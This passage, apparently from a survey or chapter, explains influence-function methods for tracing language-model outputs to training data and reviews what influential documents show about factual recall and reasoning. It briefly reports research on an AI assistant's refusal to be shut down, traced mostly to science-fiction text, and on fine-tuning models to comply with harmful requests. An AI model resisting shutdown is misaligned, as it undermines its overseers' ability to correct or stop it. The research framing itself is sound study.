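A single document usually contributes a tiny part of the curvature of a large corpus, so this error hardly matters for one document, but it can matter for groups. Suppose the data contained the point (1, 3) twice. Removing one copy would lower the fit by 0.238, but removing both would lower it by more than twice as much, 0.571. The sum of the documents' individual scores can therefore be a poor estimate of their joint effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) addresses this problem. A shortcut such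 as name bias presumably comes from thousands of documents, so the problem affects tests of shortcuts more than tests of whether a model memorised one passage.

Researchers usually want to know about a model's answer, not its parameters. They choose a measured quantity f, such as the log probability of "Sweden", and multiply the change in the parameters by the gradient of f:

influence of the example on f = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ × g

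A positive score means that more weight on the example would raise f. In the small model, f could be the prediction at x = 2. Influence functions estimate that removing the third point would lower this prediction from 2.667 to about 2.111, while refitting the model without that point gives 2. Any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters can serve as f, including the behaviour of a single attention head.

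### How EK-FAC approximates the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, still estimated influence for a model of this size by using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

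They first replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a simpler approximation that treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature. They also added a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that the calculation never divides by a number close to zero.

EK-FAC then makes the table manageable. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the table has 16 trillion entries.

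1. Treat layers as independent, by setting every entry that links weights in different layers to zero. Each layer then has its own table, which a program can invert separately.
2. Replace the layer's table with two small ones. One records how the layer's 1,000 inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its 4,000 outputs vary together. They have 1 million and 16 million entries. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other approximates the full table, and inverting the two small tables is enough to invert the product.
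3. Correct the curvature. The small tables define 4 million directions in which the layer's weights can move, and they imply a curvature for each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one from data.

In this example, EK-FAC stores 21 million numbers instead of 16 trillion. Step 2 on its own is the older K-FAC method, which assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. When they are related, step 3 corrects part of the resulting error.

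Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to the MLP sublayers and treated attention as fixed. Their scores therefore don't measure how a document changed the attention heads.

### Searching the corpus with gradients

After estimating the curvature, a researcher multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse curvature matrix once, then compares the result with the gradient of each training document. Computing the training gradients takes most of the compute. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and the simplest procedure repeats it for every query.

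They tried two ways to reduce the computation. One was to keep only the 10,000 training sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it misses any influence from text with different wording, so it is a poor way to test whether a model relies on surface overlap. The other was to compress the gradients of many queries, hold them all in memory, and compare each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. This let them scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. They acknowledge that they probably missed sequences with even more influence.

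Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched everything. Their method, TrackStar, stores a compressed gradient for every training passage, so each new query needs only one new gradient. For a passage or a query, it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for all parameters except the token embeddings.
2. Divide each number by its typical size, which the training software has already estimated. Otherwise a few parameters with very large gradients would dominate.
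3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, in which each new number is a random mixture of the old ones. Gradients that pointed in similar directions will usually still do so.
4. Correct for curvature, using a table estimated from the compressed gradients of both training passages and test queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of whatever they all share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
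5. Scale the result to length 1, so that long passages don't win merely because their gradients are large.

The score is the dot product of the passage's vector and the query's vector. Chang and colleagues applied this to an 8-billion-parameter model and its entire training corpus, which has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. The index took up 87 TB. They ran more than 5,000 factual queries without first filtering the passages by wording.

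Step 5 turns the score into a measure of how well two gradients agree in direction, so it can rank passages but does not predict how much the model would change without one of them. This step also greatly improved the ranking. Chang and colleagues tested the ranking by training the model for one more step on each of the ten top-ranked passages. Without steps 4 and 5, this raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.04 percentage points. The average gain was 1.95 points with step 5 alone and 2.11 with both steps.

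### The largest run and the cheapest method

A corpus of 160 billion tokens is small by current standards. The first Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times as many. At the same rate per token, a TrackStar index of that text would need about 8,200 TB of storage, nearly 80 times as much as an infini-gram index of the same text.

The largest model studied this way in 2025 and 2026 appears to be the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, built an index of 3.8 million examples for it and answered 1,000 queries in about 14 minutes. LoRIF saves space by storing each layer's compressed gradient, a table of numbers, as the product of two short lists. The examples came from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, so this run doesn't show what the model learned in pretraining. TrackStar's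 corpus remains the largest pretraining corpus anyone has searched this way.

The method that needs the least storage is EOGP. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) tests it on models with up to 32 billion parameters. EOGP uses EK-FAC to choose promising directions, finds the combinations of them along which the training gradients vary most, and stores only the sign of each gradient along those combinations, plus one scale per layer. For the largest model, this takes about 116 KB per example instead of 62.4 GB. Even below 16 KB, the scores were competitive with those of other compression methods that used over 100 times as much space.

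Computing time has not fallen nearly as far, because indexing still requires calculating every training gradient once. EOGP needs about 0.25 seconds per example for the 32-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA B200 GPU. At that rate, indexing TrackStar's 365 million passages would take nearly three years on one GPU, or about a day on a thousand. The index would take up only about 42 TB.

Software is now less of an obstacle. In *Bergson* (2026), Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues released a free library that includes the first open-source version of TrackStar. The library described in *dattri-LLM* (2026) computes K-FAC and EK-FAC scores 3.8 times as fast on average as an existing library, for models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

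### What the score estimates when training stops early

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss and that there was only one such minimum. Neither assumption holds for a language model, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different parameter settings would fit the data equally well.

Grosse and colleagues therefore adopt a different account of what influence functions estimate, called the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained model, gives one document extra weight ε, and finds the parameters that minimise

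(change in the model's outputs on the training data) + ε × (loss on the document) + (λ/2) × (distance the parameters move)²

where λ is the damping constant. In other words, the score describes how the finished model would shift if someone pushed it towards one document while holding the rest of its behaviour nearly fixed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study grammar, reads its scores this way and not as direct predictions of retraining.

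On several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC estimates matched this target about as well as LiSSA, a much slower iterative method, and better than plain dot products of gradients. Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the target itself captures the effects of training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

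That is a serious limitation for anyone studying mechanisms, because a document might have helped a model develop a mechanism early in training even if the finished model no longer depends on that document to maintain it. Chang and colleagues suspect something similar happens with very common facts. The model learns them early, so their gradients are small by the end of training, and passages that state them may rank lower than they should.

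One remedy is to use checkpoints from earlier in training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) does this with the checkpoints of an existing run, so it doesn't require retraining. MAGIC and SOURCE, two other methods in the Bergson library, follow the training process more closely but are hard to scale to many queries.

### Checking scores against retraining

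The usual check on influence estimates is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain a small model on many random subsets of its data. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples and compare the total with the retrained model's loss on a test item. The LDS is the rank correlation between these totals and losses across subsets, where 1 means the estimates rank the subsets perfectly and 0 means they have no predictive value.

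Li, Le and colleagues measured it for the smallest GPT-2 model, trained on Wikipedia text. Besides influence methods, they tested RepSim, which ranks training examples by how similar their activations are to the query's. LoRIF builds on LoGRA by adding further compression. The times are for 487 queries.

| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 | 287 seconds |
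| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| Gradients without curvature | 0.06 | 575 | 210 seconds |
| RepSim | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds |

EK-FAC is the most accurate, but it takes 20 hours because it recomputes the training gradients. Even its correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the variation in the ranking unexplained. Some of this unexplained variation is unavoidable, since training twice on the same data with different random choices produces different models. Li, Le and colleagues also tested removing one example at a time, using 1,024 training examples and averaging over 50 pairs of training runs. The correlation between LoRIF's scores and the measured effects was still only 0.40.

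For models too large to retrain, researchers rely on substitutes. Chang and colleagues' extra training step measures a real effect on the model, but it shows what happens when the model sees a passage again at the end of training, not what would have happened if it had never seen the passage. For models with a billion or more parameters, Heo and colleagues checked only whether EOGP's rankings agreed with those of EK-FAC. This is a reasonable test of compression, because agreement with EK-FAC closely tracked the LDS on GPT-2, but it would not reveal an error that both methods share. Li, Le and colleagues leave validation at true pretraining scale to future work.

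Checking passages for relevance can be misleading, because a passage can state a fact without being the text that most affects the model's answer. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace also uses, was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. Yet an extra training step on BM25's passages raised the probability of the answer by 0.83 points, compared with 2.11 for TrackStar's.

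### The case against influence functions, and the replies

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests, mixed with various numbers of harmless examples. They then took harmful responses from the fine-tuned models and checked whether the training example with the highest influence score for each response was a harmful one.

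When half the examples were harmful, three influence methods were right 82.5% to 95% of the time. With 20 harmful examples among 250, they were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time for Llama 2 and 10% to 21% for Mistral. Choosing at random would have been right 8% of the time. RepSim was right at least 96% of the time for both models. The influence methods did well on mathematics problems but worse than RepSim at matching sentences that express the same emotion or need the same grammatical change.

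Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes. First, with damping, the inverse of the Hessian may be nearly a constant, so the curvature correction has almost no effect. Second, fine-tuning may not have converged. Third, changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful or harmless examples moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, but only the harmful examples made the model comply with most harmful requests.

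The last argument is weak. Influence functions multiply the change in the parameters by the gradient of the behaviour in question, so two changes of the same length can have very different scores.

The first argument depends on the method. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and they studied fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. In the GPT-2 comparison above, using curvature raised the LDS from 0.06 to 0.31 for the same amount of storage. RepSim, which clearly did best in the harmful-data test, had an LDS of almost zero. It seems to be good at finding examples that resemble the query but bad at predicting what would happen without them. Resemblance may have been enough for the harmful-data test, which assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential. But Li, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the examples that each method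 selected, and RepSim's selections worked better on two of three tasks. Their results are good evidence against relying on the methods they tested for LoRA fine-tuning, but not against influence functions in general.

The most direct evidence on pretraining comes from *Under the Influence*, published in November 2026. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test items that only the model trained on all the data got right, which indicates that it had learned them from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each item were among those removed.

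For the example "The boy hurt himself", they scored each training sentence by its influence on the example minus its influence on "The boy hurt herself". This cancels the influence of text that merely makes sentences about boys more likely. For the Lindgren prompt, the equivalent would be to subtract the influence on "Norway" from the influence on "Sweden".

| Pattern | Highest share of the top ten from the removed set |
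|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a mixed corpus | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradients without a curvature correction did worst throughout. BM25 found the removed sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", because it only had to match the word.

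These shares probably understate how often the scores are right. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" was not in the removed set, but it could well help a model prefer "himself". Most of the other high-scoring sentences for grammar had a similar partial connection. For facts, it was also unclear which sentences should have scored highly, because models trained without the supporting sentences still got most of the same facts right. Only 261 Wikipedia facts met the criteria.

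Some of the high scores look like errors. About a fifth of the top sentences for Wikipedia facts were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short sentence. This matters when testing for name bias, because the scoring method could make a model seem to depend on isolated names. The study also used only one training run per condition and one small architecture.

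### Does better curvature help?

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) separates the error in K-FAC into parts caused by three approximations: treating the model's outputs as linear in its parameters, ignoring curvature between layers, and treating a layer's inputs as unrelated to its output gradients. EK-FAC's correction addresses only the third.

The correction seems to help predict the results of retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that it gives better influence estimates than K-FAC, and then uses EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative calculation. Heo and colleagues also found that EK-FAC was the best of the scalable methods they compared on GPT-2. But Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit for recovering the removed sentences, and used plain K-FAC.

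Damping is another source of error. It prevents huge parameter changes in nearly flat directions, where even a slight slope is divided by a tiny curvature. Lyu and colleagues instead restrict the calculation to a well-chosen tenth of the parameters, which lets them avoid damping, and report an error 9.6 times smaller than that of the best competing solver. They aimed to make models forget certain data, so it is unclear how much their method would improve a ranking of documents.

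### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

Influence estimates and retraining tests would both take far less compute if researchers could run them on a small model and apply the results to a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten selections of text. They compared how the choice of text affected the loss of each small model and of a model with 760 million parameters.

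A model with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computing power, usually tracked the large model closely, even on some tests where its own answers were no better than guesses. A model with 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less computing power, tracked the large model well on four of six tests but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, both question-answering tests.

This is encouraging for questions such as whether adding Wikipedia would help, but the experiment compared whole collections of text, not single documents. In a second experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used influence-based scores from language models with 125 million to 760 million parameters to choose training text for models of the largest size. Models trained on the chosen text did much better on two language tests than models trained on random text, whatever the size of the scoring model. The benefit began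 to shrink only when the scoring model had been trained with a quarter of the computing power used for the large one.

Scores that select useful training data may still fail to predict the results of retraining. Khaddaj and colleagues tested these predictions across model sizes only on image classifiers. Scores from models 1,000 times smaller did almost as well as the large model's own, with an LDS of 0.19 compared with 0.21, although neither is high.

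A small model is a riskier substitute when the goal is to rule out shortcut explanations, because it might rely on name bias where the large model has stored the fact. Its most influential documents would then suggest the wrong explanation for the large model. Grosse and colleagues found that the kind of text with the most influence differed considerably between models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters.

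### Judging attribution by its use in pretraining

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues propose a different standard in their November 2026 position paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. They argue that researchers should use attribution to find properties that make text useful for training, turn these into rules for selecting new text, and compare the results with those of selection methods that need less computation. Every method should get the same total amount of computation, including any used for attribution. They say their position fails if rules from attribution can't beat simple filters on new text under these conditions.

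An earlier study of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters illustrates the problem with scoring whole documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens, corrected for these confusions, and discouraged the model from learning the worst tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

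The example is a good argument for acting on influence scores before believing them. The proposed standard is less suited to testing a shortcut explanation, because a rule can select useful text for the wrong reason. Matlin and colleagues recognise this and distinguish between showing that a change to the data helps, showing that the explanation behind the change was right, and showing how the data shapes the model's internal computation. For the Lindgren prompt, a filter that improved the model's answers about birthplaces would be useful to a developer, but the improvement would not show whether the model had stored her birthplace or inferred it from her name.

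## What influential documents show about recall, reasoning and abstraction

Different explanations of an answer predict different influential documents. For the Lindgren prompt, influential documents about other people with Swedish-sounding names would suggest name bias, and documents about Lindgren would suggest a stored fact. Documents that mention both Lindgren and Sweden are equally consistent with a stored fact and a bare association between the two words, so influence scores can't distinguish between those two explanations.

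If a model solves (7 − 4) × 7 by retrieving memorised text, its answer should depend on documents that contain 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21. If it has learned the method, its answer should depend on documents that work through similar sums with other numbers, and largely the same documents should influence its answers to every question of that type. If it only matches wording, the most influential documents should share words with the prompt and little else.

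### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared the most influential passages for models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The table gives examples for the smallest and largest models.

| Text the model had to produce | Influential passage, 810 million | Influential passage, 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant's refusal to be shut down | Political news containing "continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay |
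| An assistant's refusal to trade safety for helpfulness | A comment on parody containing "race to the bottom" | An article on designing an AI agent's objectives |
| The answer to a sum about selling clips | A legal text about clips on an elevator | A passage calculating average numbers of friends |
| Part of a binary search program with single letters as variable names | Text repeating A, B and C | A binary search program in Java |

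Simple facts were an exception. For "Inflation is often measured using", the most influential passages often contained the answer, "the Consumer Price Index", even for the smallest model.

These examples need some caution because the researchers chose which passages to show, and the Java program ranked third. They also filtered out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such scores are errors or real influence, and the filter could hide the word matches that a shortcut explanation predicts. But they applied the filter to every model, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between small and large models.

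A translation experiment gives better evidence. The researchers translated two English queries into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the passages most influential for the English queries also influenced the translations. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. An English passage and a Korean query have almost no words in common, so matching words can't explain the influence in the larger models.

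Grosse and colleagues also checked that their method could detect copying. For six famous quotations, the 100 most influential passages all contained a nearly identical text, regardless of model size. They found no clear copying behind the assistant's ordinary answers, and no single passage dominated the influence on those answers.

### Reversing the order of a fact

The most influential passages for the prompt "The first President of the United States was" consistently mentioned the office before George Washington's name. To test whether the order mattered, Grosse and colleagues wrote passages about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and measured their influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff".

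Rewording a passage made little difference to its influence as long as the name came last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", which puts the name first, had much less influence. Deleting the office from that sentence did not change its remaining influence, which therefore came from the name alone. Order also mattered in translation. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, a passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence score of 0.116. With the Mandarin first in each pair, the score was 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

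They suggest that this happens because a transformer represents words it has already read starting in the lower layers, but works out the next word in the upper layers. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" may therefore change different parameters from those that produce the name as an answer.

The dependence of influence on word order is a problem for explanations based on co-occurrence counts, which are the same in either order. "Sweden is the birthplace of Astrid Lindgren" would count as much as a sentence that names her first, but it might do little to make "Sweden" more likely after her name. This doesn't prove that the model uses a deeper mechanism, though, since shallow phrase completion would also depend on order. Influence functions also describe small changes to a finished model, so they could miss connections between the two directions that form over longer training.

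### Which layers carried the influence

Averaged over 50 queries, influence in the 52-billion-parameter model was spread almost evenly across the layers. But most of the influence was in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation.

When Grosse and colleagues counted only influence through the middle layers, the top passages were usually the most abstract. For the inflation prompt, the top middle-layer passage discussed several economic indicators but not the Consumer Price Index, which the top passages for the lower and upper layers did mention.

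"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" presents its layerwise results as support for the claim by Meng and colleagues that models store knowledge in the middle layers. The match is loose, because most of the influence for simple facts was in the upper layers. Layerwise influence also measures where further training on a passage would alter the answer, which is different from what causal tracing measures.

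### Do models retrieve the answers to reasoning problems?

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

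Both models had to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations. The researchers chose tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time and let the models write out their steps. They looked for each answer in its 500 most influential documents. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if separate documents together contained all the steps.

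| | 7 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. One asked when the Beinecke Library opened.

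The documents that explained how to find a slope did so in code or equations. The second most influential document for (5 − 3) × 12 was a set of exercises on the order of operations. It contains 5 − 3, but it was also among the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so its method probably mattered more than that one calculation. By contrast, a trivia list giving the height of Mount Everest was the top document for a question about the tallest mountain, but was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions.

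To test this pattern more widely, Ruis and colleagues correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. In three of the four combinations of model and task, documents that influenced one question tended to influence others of the same type. The correlation was strongest for slope questions in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed little or no correlation, as did pairs from different reasoning tasks.

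The similarity between questions about slopes isn't enough to produce the correlation. Control questions that need no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?", mostly showed no correlation.

Influence scores for different slope problems might be correlated because the answers are worded similarly. The scores covered the whole written solution, and two solutions to slope problems share most of their sentences, while the control questions can be answered without those sentences. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation seems to come from the formatting of the steps, though they attribute most of it to the procedure. A stricter test would measure influence only on the calculated numbers. It could also subtract a document's influence on the same solution with a wrong number, much as Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the influence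 on "herself" from that on "himself".

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that making Olmo-3-7B begin its response with a short opening that includes "Okay" raised its accuracy on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the data for a late stage of training, "Chicken" prompted reasoning too. Training text can therefore affect whether a model reasons at all, apart from teaching it a method. Some of the influential worked solutions may have mattered mainly because they made the model more likely to write out steps.

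### What the sample of documents leaves open

Ruis and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining data, and the rest might contain the answers. If the full corpus had a trillion tokens, their sample would be 0.25% of it, and a text that occurred 100 times would have only a 22% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

They reply that the sample contained many answers to individual steps, but these did not rank highly. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents with such answers outside the top 500. One document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for a question that needed this sum. The reply is much weaker for slopes and linear equations, where they found only three such answers, so few could have ranked highly.

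Some documents containing arithmetic answers did rank highly. Of the 43 documents found to contain an answer to one of the smaller model's reasoning steps, 9 were in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 for factual answers. The arithmetic share is lower, but still about a thousand times what chance would give. Part of this excess must come from searching the top documents more thoroughly, and part from the fact that documents containing sums tend to be about arithmetic.

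Sums as simple as 7 − 4 pose a further problem. They occur so often that no single document would matter much, even if the model had memorised the result. Both accounts therefore predict a low rank.

There is still good evidence that the models don't retrieve whole worked solutions. Such retrieval would be surprising, because few documents can contain the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47). We don't yet know whether the models look up the small sums within a solution. Ruis and colleagues claim only that reasoning without retrieval appears possible, and accept that models may retrieve answers in other cases.

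Per unit of information in the answer, reasoning answers depended less on each document than factual answers did, which suggests that the models drew on a broader range of text when reasoning. But in the larger model, the top documents held a greater share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, which fits poorly with that explanation. The researchers suggest that this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, though they say the result may also be noise.

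### The role of code

Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared 50 to 62 times as often among the 50 most influential documents for reasoning as their share of the training data would predict. Other sources of code appeared about twice as often as their share would predict. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely. Ruis and colleagues therefore showed that code matters for these answers, but not that more of it always helps.

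*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and likewise found benefits across subjects, especially from difficult mathematics and easy programming problems.

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for code. The researchers pretrained models from scratch on a 10-trillion-token corpus with and without standalone programs, using other text to keep the total amount fixed. Including the programs improved programming but lowered performance on mathematical benchmarks by 14.38% overall. The researchers conclude that text mixing code or mathematics with explanations accounts better for the gains that others had credited to code.

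The two studies conflict less than they appear to. StackExchange answers typically combine code with explanation, and Zhao and colleagues kept question-and-answer pages, which they class as mixed text. Pure code also mainly hurt performance on difficult problems. The harm was small on grade-school problems, which are closer to the tasks Ruis and colleagues used. Finally, leaving out pure code made room for more mathematics, so the experiment measured a trade-off and doesn't show that pure code contributes nothing to mathematical ability.

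*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests more directly whether a model can benefit from procedures without facts. The researchers first trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. Even when the algorithmic sequences made up as little as 0.1% to 0.3% of the training tokens, these models consistently outperformed models given standard pretraining. This supports the idea that procedures can transfer to other material, although it doesn't show that Command R learned arithmetic that way.

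### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence the answer

For factual questions, Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a search method that uses a neural network to compare texts by meaning. The last column gives the average rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the correct answer after one extra training step on a retrieved passage.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in probability |
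|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

TrackStar's passages had the most effect, although it found a supporting passage for fewer facts. In a separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, training on TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences already labelled as stating the fact. TrackStar's advantage therefore wasn't due to text search picking unusually poor statements of the facts.

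Many of the influential passages were related to the answer in some other way. For the statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess.

The example most clearly linked to name bias is a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may fall back on associations between names and nationalities when it knows little about a person. Partial name matches were more common for rarer facts, as expected if models do this. Still, a single suggestive passage is weak evidence, because some top passages were noise. The one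 for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, for example, advertised a podcast about comics.

The two kinds of document overlapped more as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as training went on, but they still did not overlap completely in the largest model. Chang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states the facts. The largest model also answered twice as many of the factual questions correctly as the smallest (32% and 16%), which may explain part of the increase.

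### Why text search and influence estimates can both be right

A document can influence an answer without stating the fact, as the Amsterdam passages did, or state the fact without having much influence.

Text that states a fact can have little influence because a model learns little from what it already predicts well. If it gives the next token in a passage a probability of p, the gradient for that token is

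gradient of the loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log[p / (1 − p)]. At p = 0.2 the first factor is 0.8, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01, which is 80 times smaller. Biographies that taught the model Lindgren's nationality early in training may therefore have almost no influence by the end.

Repetition has a similar effect. If a thousand documents give her birthplace, removing one hardly changes the answer, though removing all of them might.

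This limits what influence scores can show about name bias. Suppose the top documents for "Sweden" are about other Swedes, while a search finds hundreds that give Lindgren's birthplace. The model may be relying on her name, or it may have learned the fact so well that documents about her no longer have much measured influence. Reliance on the name would be a more convincing explanation for an obscure person whose birthplace appears nowhere in the corpus.

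### How much of the disagreement is error?

Some of the mismatch comes from faults in the estimates. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented functions that each always return the same value. The model could only have learned about a function from the documents describing it, so a good attribution method should rank those documents first.

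Most gradient-based methods did badly. TRAK, a forerunner of TrackStar, found the right document about 90% of the time when each function had only one, but with 50 documents per function, fewer than 10% of its top-ranked documents were correct. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

The relevant evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and scoring the whole document diluted it. Yu and colleagues counted only the tokens with the highest scores and used the gradient of the negative log-odds, which removes the factor of 1 − p. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for plain gradient comparisons.

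To test whether the new scores measure influence better, and don't just improve retrieval, the researchers removed the top-ranked documents from another fact dataset and retrained. The drop in factual accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the new gradient alone, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. This is good evidence that the usual scores miss documents that matter, at least in fine-tuning. Nobody has yet repeated the TrackStar comparison on a pretraining corpus with these changes, so it is unclear how much of that gap would remain.

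BM25's advantage also depends on the test. When *DATE-LM* (2025) consistently altered the labels in its factual data so that matching words no longer revealed the source, the attribution methods outperformed BM25. In retraining checks, removing the examples these methods identified changed the model's factual answers the most.

### Explaining an output and explaining a mechanism

Even perfect influence scores for an answer would not show how the model computes it. For example, the most influential documents for a slope question might all explain the formula. The model may have learned to subtract and divide, or it may have learned only the order of the steps while recalling each difference from memory. These documents would help in both cases.

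The refusal to be shut down raises the same difficulty. The passages that influenced the largest model's response were mostly science fiction about humanlike machines, and Grosse and colleagues reasonably prefer the simple explanation that the model was imitating such text. They could not rule out that it was planning, because if it had learned to plan from many documents, each would have contributed too little to stand out.

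Ruis and colleagues, like Grosse and colleagues, measured influence only through the MLP sublayers, although some forms of reasoning happen mostly in attention heads.

Training on controlled data makes it easier to look for the mechanism behind an ability. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) studies models trained on sequences from simple algorithms and tries to locate the structures inside them that help with later tasks. It finds that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular abilities. For a model trained on ordinary text, a more direct approach is to measure a document's influence on a component, such as one attention head, instead of on the model's answer.

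## Tracing an attention head to training text, and retraining on altered data

Researchers can estimate a training document's influence on a single component by using a score for that component in place of the model's answer. Chen and colleagues did this for attention heads, then retrained the models on altered data to check the estimates. Other researchers have retrained models without estimating influence, for example to find out whether a model still learns a fact after they delete the documents that contain both names in the fact.

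### A score for one attention head

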